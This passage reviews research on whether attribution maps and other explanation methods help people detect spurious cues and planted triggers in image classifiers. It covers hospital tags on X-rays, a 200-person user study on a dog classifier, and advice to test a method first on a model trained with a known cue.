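Adebayo and colleagues studied what people can find when they don't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Users could confirm with attribution maps that a model relied on the tag or the stripes if they already knew about the cue and made the map for an image that contained it. The maps were less effective for the blur.

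Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who doesn't know the cue by comparing maps from normal networks with maps from networks that relied on it, using only pictures without the cue. These comparisons couldn't conclusively reveal the reliance. This is expected for a visible tag, because a map can't mark something that isn't in the picture. A user who looked through the training set might still notice tagged pictures and wonder about them.

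The maps also gave false positives. When Adebayo and colleagues added a cue to a picture, some methods could indicate that even a normal network relied on it. A method that marks any sharp edge will highlight a hospital tag whether or not the network uses it.

In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. Without a warning about possible spurious cues, none of the explanations helped people detect when the classifier relied on such cues. With a warning, only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues. This method measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user specifies, so the user must already suspect the right concept.

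*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also considers unknown cues and concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective for detecting them. It proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation.

### Planted and learned features

Planted features may be easier to find than those that networks learn by themselves. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. In half of Denain and Steinhardt's networks with triggers, 30% to 50% of the training data contained the trigger. Naturally occurring spurious features may appear in far fewer pictures.

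The kind of feature matters as well as its strength. In Casper and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary objects were the weakest triggers, yet people identified them most often from the fooling patches. Image generators draw objects well, and people can easily name them. People rarely identified the style triggers, although these were much stronger. Features that spread over the whole picture, such as the slightly different look of X-rays from two scanners, may be similarly hard to find.

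An artificial network can also be an unfairly difficult test. In Zhang and colleagues' colour counter, a pixel stops counting as soon as one of its colour values changes by a single step out of 255. At the exact target colour, the output falls whether a colour value increases or decreases, so the gradient is not well defined there. Trained networks normally respond more gradually, so a gradient method that fails on the colour counter might work better on them.

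Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real model, developers train a similar model that is certain to use a known cue and check that the chosen method marks it. This dry run is most useful if the planted cue resembles the one the developer is worried about. A developer worried about differences between scanners would plant a faint change across the whole picture, because a method that finds a bright watermark may still miss such a change.
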